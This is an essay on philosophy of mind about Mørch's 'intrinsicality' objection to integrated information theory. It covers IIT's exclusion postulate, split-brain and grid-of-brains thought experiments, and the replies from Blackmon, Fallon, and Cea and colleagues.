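# Hedda Hassel Mørch's intrinsicality objection to integrated information theory

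## What integrated information theory says, and what "intrinsic" means

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has since revised several times, with colleagues mostly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They use "consciousness" to mean experience, so a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) list some of the facts they want the theory to explain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the parts of the brain that support consciousness, yet it seems to contribute nothing. Consciousness fades early in sleep, although the brain stays active. They explain these facts by proposing that consciousness depends on how far a system acts on itself as a single whole, which IIT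 measures as integrated information, and not on the number of neurons or the amount of activity as such.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a physical system is conscious if and only if it has more integrated information than every system it overlaps, larger or smaller. Whether a system meets this condition depends partly on the systems it overlaps, so IIT seems to make consciousness depend on things outside the conscious system. *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019), by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, examines this objection, which she calls the intrinsicality problem. IIT's proponents use the word "intrinsic" differently from philosophers.

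### From experience to physical systems

Most neuroscientists who study consciousness start with the brain and look for activity that goes along with experience. Tononi's group starts with experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. In the 2023 version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin from the bare fact that experience exists. They then add five properties that they think every conceivable experience must have, and they call these the axioms:

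- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for itself.
- Information: it is specific, this experience and not another.
- Integration: it is unitary, and does not reduce to several separate experiences.
- Exclusion: it is definite, with a certain content and no more or less.
- Composition: it has a structure, made of parts and the relations between them.

They give the example of a person who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person. It is this particular experience, and its left and right halves are not separate experiences. It includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head. It also has parts that are related to each other, such as the body lying on the bed.

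Each axiom has a counterpart about physical systems, called a postulate. In IIT, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the ability to change other things and be changed by them. A conscious system must have this power over itself (intrinsicality). It must single out one specific cause and one specific effect (information), do so as a whole that does not reduce to its parts (integration), and consist of a definite set of units (exclusion). Its subsets must also have causes and effects of their own within the system (composition).

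Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axiom to postulate as an "inference to a good explanation". Because this isn't a deduction, someone could agree that experience is definite and still reject the exclusion postulate. Albantakis and colleagues also hold that an experience is identical to, not just correlated with, the structure of causes and effects that a conscious system specifies.

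### How to find a complex

A system that meets all the postulates is a complex. The procedure for finding a complex applies in principle to any network of units with distinct states, such as neurons that fire or stay silent, but researchers can carry it out in full only for tiny simulated networks.

The analyst starts with a table that gives, for each state of the network, the probability of each possible next state. To fill it in, the analyst has to set the network to each state in turn and record what follows. Just watching the network run is not enough, because two units may go on and off together without affecting each other. The analyst then chooses a set of units as a candidate system and holds the states of all other units fixed as the candidate's background conditions.

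The analyst next measures the candidate system's power over itself. This means finding the next state whose probability the present state raises furthest above chance, and the previous state that best accounts for the present one. The score also depends on how probable the selected state is, so a system that spreads its influence over many possible outcomes scores lower.

The analyst then divides the candidate into parts, replaces the signals that cross the division with random noise, and calculates again. Suppose the intact system brings about its selected effect with probability p, and the divided system does so with probability q. The loss is

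p × log₂(p / q).

A matching formula gives the loss on the side of causes, and the smaller of the two losses counts. Of the many ways to divide a system, the analyst looks for the one whose loss is smallest relative to the largest loss that a division of that kind could cause. This adjustment lets the procedure separate two dense clusters at the few connections between them, where it would otherwise tend to split off a single unit. The loss across the chosen division is the system's integrated information, which IIT 4.0 writes as φs. If some division causes no loss, φs is zero and the candidate is not one system. φs is always zero for a network in which signals run only forwards, because its later units never act on the earlier ones.

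The last step is to compare the candidate's φs with that of every system it overlaps. Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units, A, B and C, with A off and the other two on. The pair AB has a φs of 0.17, unit A alone has 0.04, and all three units together have 0.13. The pair has a higher φs than any system it overlaps, so it is a complex, and C is not part of it even though C interacts with it. The analyst then sets A and B aside and searches the remaining units for another complex, repeating this until there are no more to find. No two complexes can share a unit. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, the procedure excludes them and selects the system with the next highest φs that is not tied.

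The same comparison determines the scale of the units. The units could be neurons, groups of neurons or molecules, and the right scale is whichever gives the complex the highest φs.

Mørch and most other critics wrote before IIT 4.0 and discuss "maximal Φ". In the 2014 version, the maximum of Φ identified the conscious system, and its value gave the amount of consciousness. IIT 4.0 uses φs to identify the conscious system, called the complex. Φ then measures how much consciousness the complex has, and is now the sum of the integrated information of all the parts and relations inside it. "Maximal Φ" in the older papers therefore corresponds to maximal φs in IIT 4.0.

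### Background conditions

IIT holds the outside units fixed in order to measure only the power a system has over itself. Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024), in *Glossary of IIT Terms*, describe background conditions as the context in which a system sits. They suggest that the context for the conscious part of a human brain probably includes the supply of oxygenated blood, activity below the cortex and the state of the cells that relay signals from the senses.

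These units contribute nothing to the total, but their states still affect the result. In a small example from IIT's proponents, unit I sends signals to unit B, B sends signals to itself and to unit O, and O sends nothing back. The candidate is B alone, since IIT 4.0 allows a complex of one unit if that unit acts on itself. Of the two units outside the candidate, only unit I can affect B. When unit I is off, B has an 80% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise flips. When unit I is on, B is almost certain to be on at the next step, whatever its current state.

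The only connection to cut in a one-unit system is the unit's connection to itself. When I is off, cutting that connection leaves B with an even chance of being on or off, so p is 0.8, q is 0.5, and the loss is 0.8 × log₂(1.6), or about 0.54. The calculation for causes gives the same figure, provided I was also off one step earlier. If I is on, and "almost certain" means 99% from either starting state, cutting the connection changes nothing. B has a 99% chance of being on either way, so p equals q and the loss is zero. B therefore has power over itself only when I is off, even though its mechanism is the same in both cases and its state may be too.

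The versions of IIT differ in how they treat the outside units. Oizumi and colleagues hold them at their actual past and present states. Albantakis and colleagues use the actual present state to calculate effects. For causes, they average over the outside units' possible earlier states, weighting each by how well it fits the present state. In both versions a system's integrated information is relative to its background conditions, which is one of Mørch's grounds for calling it extrinsic.

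### Why only one of the overlapping systems

Many overlapping systems have some integrated information. A region of the brain may have it, as may the same region without one neuron, or the whole brain. According to the exclusion postulate, at most one of these overlapping systems is conscious. The exclusion axiom does not obviously imply this. It concerns the borders of a single experience, and two experiences with perfectly sharp borders could presumably exist in systems that share some neurons. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, also finds the relation between the axiom and the postulate unclear.

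Tononi's main defence of the postulate is an argument from parsimony. Oizumi and colleagues present it using the example of a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones. When the neuron fires, the cause could be the strong synapses alone, the strong synapses plus some weak ones, all the synapses plus stray receptors and passing cosmic rays, and so on. They apply Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than one needs, and allow only one cause. In IIT, to exist is to make a difference, so whatever makes more of a difference exists more. The single cause should therefore be the one whose removal would make the most difference, which in their example is the strong synapses alone. IIT 4.0 generalises this reasoning as the principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most". Applied to whole systems, the principle selects the one with the highest φs and excludes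 the systems that overlap it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection* (2012), doubts that the razor works for whole systems. Tononi had used it to argue that when two conscious people talk, a further consciousness belonging to the pair would be an unnecessary entity. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is also unnecessary once we have accepted its proton and electron. He adds that Tononi attributes a little experience even to a photodiode, and so is in a weak position to object that group minds are odd.

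The objection seems good, at least against the razor on its own. A neuron's firing is one event that needs one explanation, so a second complete cause would have nothing left to explain. It is harder to say what would make a second conscious system superfluous. The principle of maximal existence answers this, but only for someone who already accepts that existence comes in degrees and that the lesser candidates do not exist at all.

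### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Philosophers apply the word "intrinsic" mainly to properties. Mørch's example of an intrinsic property is height, which doesn't change merely because your surroundings do. Being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic, because you lose that property when somebody taller walks in.

Surroundings affect almost everything, so the definition of an intrinsic property allows it to depend causally on things outside its bearer, but not constitutively. Consciousness depends causally on oxygen, because a lack of oxygen damages the brain and the damage ends the experience. Mørch argues that if the oxygen in a room miraculously vanished while every brain carried on exactly as before, everybody would stay conscious. Being the tallest person in a room depends constitutively on other people, because their heights are part of what being the tallest consists in. When a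 taller person comes in, you stop being the tallest even if nothing happens to your body.

David Lewis proposed that a property is intrinsic if perfect duplicates can never differ in whether they have it, however different their surroundings. Relations among a thing's own parts do not count as surroundings, since a duplicate would have them too. So consciousness could depend entirely on how a brain's neurons connect with one another and still be intrinsic.

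IIT's first axiom also calls experience intrinsic, but seemingly in a different sense. Albantakis and colleagues write, "Experience is intrinsic: it exists for itself." The matching postulate requires a conscious system to "take and make a difference within itself". On Mørch's reading, both statements describe a relation that the conscious thing has to itself, and a thing can have such a relation and still depend on other things. For example, a town can govern itself, but whether it is the largest self-governing town in the county depends on the other towns.

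Integrated information theory and philosophy also use "intrinsic" differently when describing ordinary objects. Grasso and colleagues call a rock an extrinsic entity because it is not a complex and so does not exist for itself. This is part of a wider view that only conscious things exist in the full sense. A philosopher would say that the rock has many intrinsic properties, such as its shape.

Oizumi and colleagues call experience an "intrinsic property" of a complex, which looks closer to the philosophers' usage. They explain that the complex has its experience from its own perspective, without needing an external observer. But some extrinsic properties, such as being the tallest person in the room, don't need an observer either. Mørch concludes that one can accept IIT's axiom without contradiction while denying that consciousness is intrinsic in the philosophers' sense.

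## A healing split brain and a growing grid of brains: Mørch's objection

The first brief statement of the intrinsicality problem is a footnote from 2016. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, was discussing a suggestion by Thomas Nagel that a particle might have a mind of its own in isolation, but contribute to a larger mind inside the right kind of complex system. Chalmers remarked that this suggestion and IIT's exclusion postulate share a counterintuitive consequence. Two systems could be exactly alike inside, and yet one could be conscious and the other not, because of what surrounds them. Three years later Mørch developed the remark into a full argument, which runs as follows:

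1. Consciousness is an intrinsic property.
2. Having more integrated information than every overlapping system is an extrinsic property.
3. An intrinsic property cannot be identical to an extrinsic one.
4. Therefore consciousness is not identical to having more integrated information than every overlapping system.

Other philosophical critics of IIT mostly attack its axioms, or the step from the axioms to the postulates. If they are right, IIT loses one source of support, but the experimental evidence for it still counts. Mørch's argument is more threatening because, if it works, the identity IIT proposes is impossible whatever the experiments show. The third premise follows from the definitions, and the first rests on intuition. Mørch defends the second with two cases.

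### The corpus callosum and the grid

The corpus callosum is the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Some patients with a severed corpus callosum give one answer aloud while their left hand points to another, and some researchers conclude that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the damage lowers the integrated information of the area spanning both hemispheres until each hemisphere has more than the whole, and each then becomes a complex.

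Mørch imagines the damage healing. At some point the spanning area regains the highest integrated information, and the two streams merge into one. The repair ends each hemisphere's separate consciousness, yet it happens in the corpus callosum, outside both hemispheres, and need not change anything inside them. Integrated information depends on what the units would do in every possible state, so the spanning area's value should rise as soon as the healed fibres can carry a signal, before any signal crosses and changes the hemispheres.

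The other case concerns things much further away. A grid is a repetitive network in which each unit connects in the same way to a few neighbours. According to IIT, the integrated information of the right kind of grid grows in proportion to its number of units, without limit. Tononi accepts this and uses it to explain why human consciousness seems to depend on the back of the cortex, which contains large grid-like structures.

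In Mørch's grid, each unit is a whole brain. A grid of ten brains has far less integrated information than any one of them. Each new brain slightly raises the grid's value but doesn't change the value of any single brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one brain has a value of 1,000 and each brain adds a billionth to the grid. The grid's value equals a single brain's at the trillionth brain and exceeds it at the next. At that moment every brain in the grid loses its own consciousness, including brains too far from the new one for its influence to have reached them.

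Tononi told Mørch that real connections are noisy. With any noise, adding units beyond a certain number no longer raises a grid's integrated information, so a grid of brains might never overtake a brain. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, even if nature never produces one. That possibility is enough for her objection, because identical properties must occur together in every possible case. She adds that, even with noise, a smaller grid might overtake conscious units that have less integrated information than a brain. Her answer seems right, and the split-brain example doesn't need an enormous grid anyway.

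### Why IIT's own axiom does not settle the matter

Mørch does not argue that IIT contradicts its own first axiom, which calls experience intrinsic. This is because she reads the axiom as saying only that consciousness is not *purely* extrinsic, and the brains in the grid have causal power over themselves both before and after the last brain joins.

The problem remains on this reading because the first premise comes from an ordinary belief, not from the axiom. The belief is that you cannot end someone's consciousness by changing things elsewhere unless the change affects their brain. IIT still conflicts with that belief, though its proponents could give up the belief without rewriting their axiom.

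### A global workspace without one of its neurons

Mørch's main reply on IIT's behalf is that its rivals face the same problem. According to global workspace theory, one of the best-known rivals, the brain is conscious when it makes information available to many specialised processes at once through a shared network, the workspace. If you don't count one of the neurons in this network, the rest still qualify as a workspace. The same is true if you leave out a different neuron, or any two. So if being a workspace is enough for consciousness, one brain contains a vast number of conscious systems that share almost all their neurons.

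A workspace theorist could say that only the largest workspace is conscious. But whether a workspace is the largest depends on whether it is attached to further neurons that would make a larger one, so being the largest is an extrinsic property. The theorist could also say that the workspace causes consciousness without constituting it, and that the cause is extrinsic but the effect is not. Mørch concludes that almost any theory has to reject one of three claims:

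- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- More fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

She makes the same argument against the theory of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, who tie consciousness to coordinated quantum events inside neurons. Adding or removing one such event would usually leave another set that qualifies for consciousness.

Mørch allows some exceptions. A theory could require a workspace of one exact size, or a workspace with no smaller workspace inside it. Whether a network meets either condition depends only on the network itself. But brains differ in size and structure, and a single brain passes through many conscious states, so requiring an exact size would exclude states that are plainly conscious. Requiring the smallest workspace makes it hard to explain how a child's consciousness develops. As the brain grows, a larger workspace forms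 around the smallest one, but the smallest one normally doesn't change, so the child's consciousness wouldn't change either.

These theories probably do not escape the trilemma at all. In *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004), Peter Unger describes two collections of water droplets that are equal in number and share all but one droplet each, so both have the same claim to be the cloud. Two workspaces of exactly the same size could overlap in this way, and so could two workspaces that contain no smaller workspace. If that is right, the trilemma is even harder to avoid than Mørch suggests.

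Several philosophers had already seen much of this. Trenton Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, raised the full trilemma for whole persons with the example of a woman who loses a finger. If she is conscious afterwards, then the rest of her body seemingly qualified as a second conscious being beforehand. Theodore Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, replied that consciousness is extrinsic, as being a house is. All of a house except one window would be a house if the window had never existed. Unger saw that physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical, threatens to put billions of experiencers in one chair. Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Simon both argued that physicalism leads to overlapping minds, and considered IIT's appeal to the maximum, but did not object that it makes consciousness extrinsic. Mørch's contribution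 was to apply the whole trilemma to the properties that neuroscientists identify with consciousness.

### Accepting that consciousness is extrinsic

The simplest response is to give up the intuition. Mørch doubts that the grid should trouble anyone who already accepts the split-brain case. People find causation at a distance strange, but constitutive dependence at a distance is ordinary. When a taller person enters a very large room, the tallest person there immediately stops being the tallest, even if they are at the far end.

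IIT's proponents can't use Sider's defence of extrinsic consciousness. Sider agrees that one atom could not make the difference between a rich mental life and the consciousness of a doorknob. On his view, the body minus a finger has nearly everything the person has, and fails to count as "conscious" only because it is part of something larger. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks (2003) objects that Sider has accepted the crowd of experiencers and renamed them. Whoever is right, the exclusion postulate implies that an excluded system has no unified experience of its own, whatever we call it. In the grid, then, one distant brain does make the difference between having a mental life of one's own and having none.

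Giving up intrinsicality may also fail to rule out overlap. Simon points out that two overlapping systems could have the same amount of integrated information, so that neither has the maximum alone. Mørch considers the rule that IIT 4.0 later adopted, which skips tied systems and selects the one with the next highest amount, but thinks such rules may seem arbitrary. She also notes that a series of ties could in principle shift consciousness from a large system to microscopic ones. Those who don't reject overlap in principle could instead accept a little of it when ties occur.

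Ties do not seem to be a reason to prefer another theory to IIT. Two overlapping workspaces can also tie for the largest, and probably would more often than systems in IIT, because their sizes are whole numbers of neurons. Mørch thinks IIT has a slight advantage because it defines the maximum precisely, whereas a vague definition of a workspace leaves many candidates for the largest one.

### Allowing conscious systems to overlap

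In a footnote, Chalmers traces the problem to the exclusion postulate, so one possible response is to drop the postulate. Every system with some integrated information would then be conscious, including atoms, parts of the brain, social groups and the solar system, and most of these systems would overlap others.

Many philosophers find this incredible. Merricks argues that if countless conscious beings shared his body, some of them would not survive a haircut, so getting one would be tantamount to murder. Unger accepts that many overlapping bodies digest his chocolate, but not that many overlapping minds taste it. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, reports Simon's argument that people with more neurons would contain more minds and so have a higher moral status. She does not think the moral arguments will persuade anyone who is open to overlap, because they rest on intuitions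 no firmer than the one they support. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo have also suggested that a pain may matter no more when several overlapping subjects share it, since there is still only one pain.

There may be real cases of overlap. The twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head and brain. Tatiana can see what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can see what one of Tatiana's eyes sees, and several philosophers think the twins share some experiences. But the same signals could give the twins separate but similar experiences, so the case doesn't settle whether they share any.

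Dropping exclusion also creates a problem for IIT's account of anaesthesia. A brain under anaesthesia still has some integrated information. With the postulate, IIT can explain the loss of consciousness by supposing that the whole brain then has less integrated information than its parts. Without it, the patient would presumably remain dimly conscious. In a comment on Mørch's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Roelofs replies that anyone who attributes dim experience to particles can hardly object to dim experience in an anaesthetised brain. That seems fair, although it gives up an explanation that looked attractive.

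More seriously, allowing overlap does not make consciousness intrinsic. A system's integrated information varies with the background conditions even when it isn't compared with that of other systems. Without exclusion, unit B in the earlier example would be conscious when unit I is off but not when I is on. Mørch credits Tononi with pointing out this dependence to her. He also confirmed that a change in background conditions alone can change a system's integrated information.

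Mørch sees no obvious reason why being a workspace should depend on background conditions in this way. A workspace theorist who accepts overlap can therefore keep consciousness intrinsic, while a proponent of IIT who drops exclusion cannot. This is the only point on which the trilemma leaves IIT clearly worse off than its rivals. By 2025 Mørch had come to think that no theory should allow overlap, and had offered an argument against overlap that does not rely on IIT.

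### Causing consciousness instead of constituting it

An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause. For example, being the tallest person in the room might make someone nervous, but the nervousness is still a state of that person alone. Proponents of IIT could therefore keep consciousness intrinsic by holding that complexes cause consciousness rather than being identical to it.

The best-known view of this kind is dualism, which holds that consciousness is not physical. Its main difficulty is that physical events seem to have sufficient physical causes. If the activity of neurons is enough to make you pull your hand from a flame, a non-physical pain would contribute nothing to causing that movement.

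Russellian monism is an attempt to avoid this. Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how things behave and relate to one another, but not what they are in themselves. An electron's mass, for example, is known only by its effects, including resistance to acceleration. Russellian monists propose that consciousness, or some simpler "protoconscious" property, lies behind such behaviour. Consciousness then matters to the physical world without adding new forces, because it is the thing whose behaviour physicists describe.

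In its standard form, this view doesn't help IIT. It treats human consciousness as nothing more than the simple consciousness of particles in a certain arrangement. If the arrangement must be a complex, human consciousness again depends constitutively on what lies outside it.

Mørch suggests combining IIT with the fusion view, which she and William Seager had both developed earlier. On this view, when particles come together in the right way, a law of nature makes their simple minds fuse into one. The original minds no longer exist separately, so no minds overlap. The new mind also has a causal role, because it replaces them as what underlies the particles' physical behaviour. For IIT, the law would be that fusion happens whenever a system becomes a complex.

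She thinks this may be IIT's best option, partly because IIT already accepts many of the implications that make it hard to believe. With or without fusion, IIT comes close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, because even a proton has some integrated information. IIT also provides one simple law for atoms, cells and brains, whereas a workspace theorist would need either a law that applies only to brains or a list of separate laws.

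IIT's proponents would also have to make considerable concessions, giving up the claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects and accepting a new fundamental law for which physicists have no evidence. Chalmers argues that if particles' minds merge, one should expect the particles to merge as well. Something like this happens in quantum entanglement, but it is doubtful that entanglement in the brain is stable enough, or has the right structure, to account for human experience. If the minds merge and the particles do not, he thinks the worry about what consciousness does comes back. Mørch replies that a fusion that physics cannot detect is odd but coherent.

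A fusion law also makes the grid harder to accept. Mørch could defend constitutive dependence on distant things by comparing it to being the tallest person in the room, which depends on who else is there. But under a fusion law, the last brain to join the grid helps *cause* the change in brains far away, apparently without any signal passing between them. She acknowledges in a footnote that her earlier defence may not cover this.

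Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, also describes a real incompatibility over scale between the two theories as they stand. Suppose that a brain's integrated information peaks at the scale of neurons. According to IIT, replacing the neurons with silicon ones that work identically at that scale would leave the experience unchanged. But silicon and carbon behave differently at smaller scales, and a Russellian panpsychist has to explain that by a difference in consciousness. Exclusion rules out separate minds in the atoms, so there is no difference in consciousness that could explain it. One of her remedies, which would require changing IIT, is to let the small-scale structure affect the qualities of an experience, such as how red looks, but not the relations among those qualities.

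Tononi does not accept the Russellian interpretation. In *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch reports that Tononi confirmed this to him in conversation. Birch came to think that, according to IIT, conscious subjects are the basic things in the world, and neurons and particles exist only for such subjects. If he is right, a fusion law that starts from particles and produces minds reverses the order of explanation.

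## Identical logic gates and a three-unit network: the replies

Mørch hoped to keep consciousness intrinsic by treating it as something a law of nature produces whenever a system becomes a complex. In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021), the philosopher James Blackmon argues that this doesn't work and that IIT's proponents should accept overlapping minds instead. He starts from a pair of logic gates, simple devices whose output depends on their inputs.

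### The placement argument

In one of Tononi's teaching examples, three gates, A, B and C, form a complex inside a larger circuit. According to IIT, ABC is conscious and the pair AB is not, because AB overlaps ABC and has less integrated information. Blackmon imagines a physical duplicate of the pair, AB*, which is not part of any such complex. Instead of C and the rest of the circuit, a few simple units send AB* exactly the signals that AB receives, at the same times. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, compare these units to the pins on a music box's cylinder.

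AB and AB* go through the same states. Unlike the preset units, C would respond to a change in AB, but this should make little difference to the calculation, since the analyst holds outside units fixed. If neither gate in AB* has more integrated information alone than the two have together, AB* is a complex. AB* is then conscious and AB is not, although they are physically alike. Blackmon calls this the placement argument.

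This example improves on the split-brain case in one respect. In the split-brain case, signals soon cross the healed fibres, and one could easily suspect that they explain the loss of separate consciousness. In this example the inputs are the same by design, so the two pairs never need to diverge.

In philosophy, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious being that lacks consciousness itself. Philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable, as part of an argument that consciousness is not physical. Oizumi and colleagues had already accepted "zombies" in a weaker sense: unconscious networks that behave like a conscious system but have a different internal structure. The placement argument implies that zombies in the full sense are possible. They probably also exist, because IIT attributes consciousness to very simple systems, and some of these must have duplicates inside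 larger complexes.

A person could become a zombie too. Blackmon imagines neuroscientists who connect the conscious part of your brain to a larger complex, while making sure that your neurons fire just as they would have anyway. He also points out that anyone who knows that they are conscious and that IIT is true can work out, without looking, that no larger system containing them has more integrated information than they do. A zombie duplicate would follow the same reasoning and reach a false conclusion.

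### What counts as a duplicate

Blackmon thinks the argument also defeats Mørch's solution. Even if being a complex causes consciousness without constituting it, AB* is still conscious and AB isn't, so he concludes that consciousness is still not intrinsic. This follows from his definition of "intrinsic", which is stricter than Mørch's. She excludes only constitutive dependence on outside things, while he counts a property as intrinsic only if every physical duplicate of its bearer has it too.

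The argument seems to depend mostly on the word "physical". Lewis's own test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* reproduces, is about *perfect* duplicates. On the fusion view, consciousness is a fundamental property, so two systems that match physically but differ in consciousness are not perfect duplicates. The simple minds in AB have merged into the mind of ABC, while those in AB* have merged into the mind of AB*. Mørch could accept everything Blackmon says about the gates and still call consciousness intrinsic by Lewis's test.

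Blackmon's definition would also make consciousness extrinsic on most forms of dualism, because most dualists think that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness. That is strange, since dualists generally regard an experience as a state of its subject alone.

His argument does show that, on the fusion view, a system's physical properties do not determine whether it is conscious. Mørch can accept this, because the view already adds a fundamental law to physics. But the law now looks odder, because only C's presence prevents the pair from having a mind of its own, even though the preset units have exactly the same effects on the gates.

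### Anaesthetising half a brain

Blackmon would rather give up the exclusion postulate. AB and AB* could then both be conscious, and so could an astronomical number of overlapping systems in every brain. He accepts that this is strange, but points out that a thing and its parts can all have a mass and a temperature, and physicists don't assign these properties to only one of them. He adds that introspection can't rule out overlap, since each of the many minds in a brain would find only itself and report that it was alone. He seems right about introspection. But the comparison with mass shows only that some properties can belong to overlapping things, not that consciousness is one of them.

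Blackmon's evidence comes mainly from the Wada test. Before some brain operations, doctors anaesthetise each hemisphere in turn to find out which one supports the patient's language and memory. Some patients remember what it was like to lose the ability to name objects while the left hemisphere was anaesthetised. The left hemisphere cannot have noticed the loss, so presumably the right did, perhaps together with structures below the cortex. Blackmon argues that this part of the brain must have been conscious before the loss in order to notice it. The larger system that included both hemispheres was conscious then too, so two conscious systems overlapped. When doctors anaesthetise the right hemisphere, a different part is left to notice the loss, and the same reasoning applies to it.

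A proponent of IIT would say instead that consciousness moves, with the complex shrinking to the right hemisphere, spreading again as the anaesthetic wears off, and later shrinking to the left. Blackmon objects that the right hemisphere would then either have false memories of using words or remember the experience of a different conscious system. He adds that a magnetic pulse can disable a small area of cortex for a few milliseconds, so conscious systems would have to come into being and vanish just as quickly.

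Neither objection seems strong. The patient who could use words a minute ago is the same person now, even if a smaller part of the brain supports their consciousness. That part still has whatever connections earlier experience left in it, so there is no reason to expect it to behave as if it had just woken up for the first time. Blackmon does expect this, so he counts patients' reports of continuity as confirming overlap, but both views predict those reports. Anyone who accepts the exclusion postulate should already expect some complexes to be very brief.

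The testimony is weak in any case. Blackmon quotes one post from an epilepsy forum, whose author noticed nothing unusual when the right hemisphere was anaesthetised but had "no words" when the left was. The author presumably wrote it after both hemispheres had recovered, so it doesn't show which part of the brain was conscious during the test, let alone beforehand. The author also compares the experience to having a word on the tip of your tongue, which is a difficulty in the moment and need not involve a memory of earlier consciousness. The same limits apply to the account of Blackmon's other main witness, the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who described realising during a stroke that the writing on a business card no longer looked like writing.

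Blackmon agrees with Mørch that dropping exclusion would not make consciousness intrinsic, because integrated information would still depend on background conditions. He compares integrated information to weight, which varies with gravity, and suggests looking for the equivalent of mass, a fixed property of the system that determines its integrated information in any given surroundings. One candidate is the system's present state together with a full description of how its units would respond to every possible input. This property would be intrinsic, but if consciousness were this property, a change in background conditions could never end it without first changing the system itself. IIT's proponents might then have to revise their account of sleep, because they count activity below the cortex, which helps to keep people awake, as a likely background condition.

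### Whether the gates exist

IIT's proponents could answer that the critics have misunderstood the word "intrinsic". Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024), in *Only consciousness truly exists?*, cite the IIT Wiki, where Tononi's group explains the theory, for the reply that IIT does not use the word in the standard philosophical sense. In IIT's sense, an experience exists *for* itself, but not necessarily *by* itself. This reply makes IIT consistent, as Mørch had already accepted, but it requires conceding that consciousness may not be intrinsic in Lewis's sense, so it does not remove the zombies.

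A bolder answer is that AB does not exist. According to Fallon and Blackmon, Tononi and his colleague Matteo Grasso confirmed to them in 2021 that IIT's proponents would deny that AB and AB* are duplicates. On this view, AB* exists for itself and AB does not, so AB cannot be a zombie version of AB*.

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) apply the same reasoning to people. If a person's complex consists of neurons, the neurons do not also exist, either as neurons or as small conscious beings. They write that speaking to a person is not speaking to that person's neurons. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch takes this to mean that neurons are stable appearances that a neurosurgeon can use to control someone's experience.

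Tononi and Boly have two main reasons for this view. The first is that experience is the only thing each of us directly knows to exist, and a universe that nobody experienced would not exist for anyone. They infer that conscious things exist absolutely and everything else exists relative to them. The second is that if neurons existed in their own right and produced a person's speech, consciousness would have nothing left to cause. The second reason is better because it addresses a problem that many theories of consciousness share. The first seems to infer what exists from what we can know for certain.

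The denial is also hard to combine with the rest of IIT. The composition postulate gives subsets of a complex, such as AB, causal power of their own, and IIT equates physical existence with causal power. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that IIT's proponents may be using "exist" in two senses. They add that an X-ray beam could pass through A and B and miss C, so the pair doesn't seem to need an observer to pick it out.

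They then ask what having causal power requires. On what they call the narrow reading, a thing exists only if it is disposed to interact with other things and there is something else for it to interact with. There is nothing outside the universe, so on this reading the universe does not exist. Neither does a lone electron so far from everything else that not even light can travel between them. On the wide reading, the disposition is enough. The universe and the electron then exist, but so does AB, because it would interact with other things in the right circumstances. IIT's proponents therefore cannot deny that AB exists without also denying that the universe does.

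IIT's test for true existence is power over *oneself*, which both readings leave out, so this dilemma is less damaging than it looks. The universe as a whole can't be a complex, because then nobody inside it would be conscious. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that IIT's proponents could accept that the universe exists only extrinsically, for the conscious beings in it. Tononi and Boly come close to saying this when they describe the universe as condensing into many separate complexes, and they think that planets and stars probably exist only for others. A lone electron would exist if it acted on itself, but Fallon and Blackmon cite an objection from van Stekelenburg and Edwards that an electron's charge does not repel the electron itself.

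Fallon and Blackmon mention a further problem in a footnote. If AB does not exist because it is part of ABC, then whether a pair of gates exists depends on what it is connected to. If C and the rest of the circuit replaced the preset units around AB*, AB* would stop existing without any change inside it. The placement argument then shows that existence is extrinsic. That seems worse for IIT than the original conclusion, because IIT's proponents describe the existence of conscious things as absolute.

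### One unit switches on

Cea and colleagues give a numerical example using IIT 4.0. Their network is different from the earlier one, though it also has three units called A, B and C. A and B are on, and C is off. A and B excite each other, as do A and C, and B has a weak connection to itself. AB has a higher φs than any system that overlaps it, so it is the complex. They then switch C on and give it a connection to itself, leaving A and B as they were.

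| Pair | φs with C off and no self-connection | φs with C on and a self-connection |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| AC | 0.28 | 0.30 |

AC is now the complex, so AB is no longer conscious, although nothing inside AB has changed.

AB stops being conscious because of both the exclusion postulate and the dependence of φs on background conditions, the two features that led Mørch to call integrated information extrinsic. AC's new score of 0.30 would not have beaten AB's original 0.32, but AB's score also falls, because C sends signals to A and is therefore one of AB's background conditions. AB would have stayed conscious if φs did not depend on background conditions or, with a slightly lower φs, if IIT had no exclusion postulate. When two systems have nearly equal scores, a small change can be enough to determine which one is conscious.

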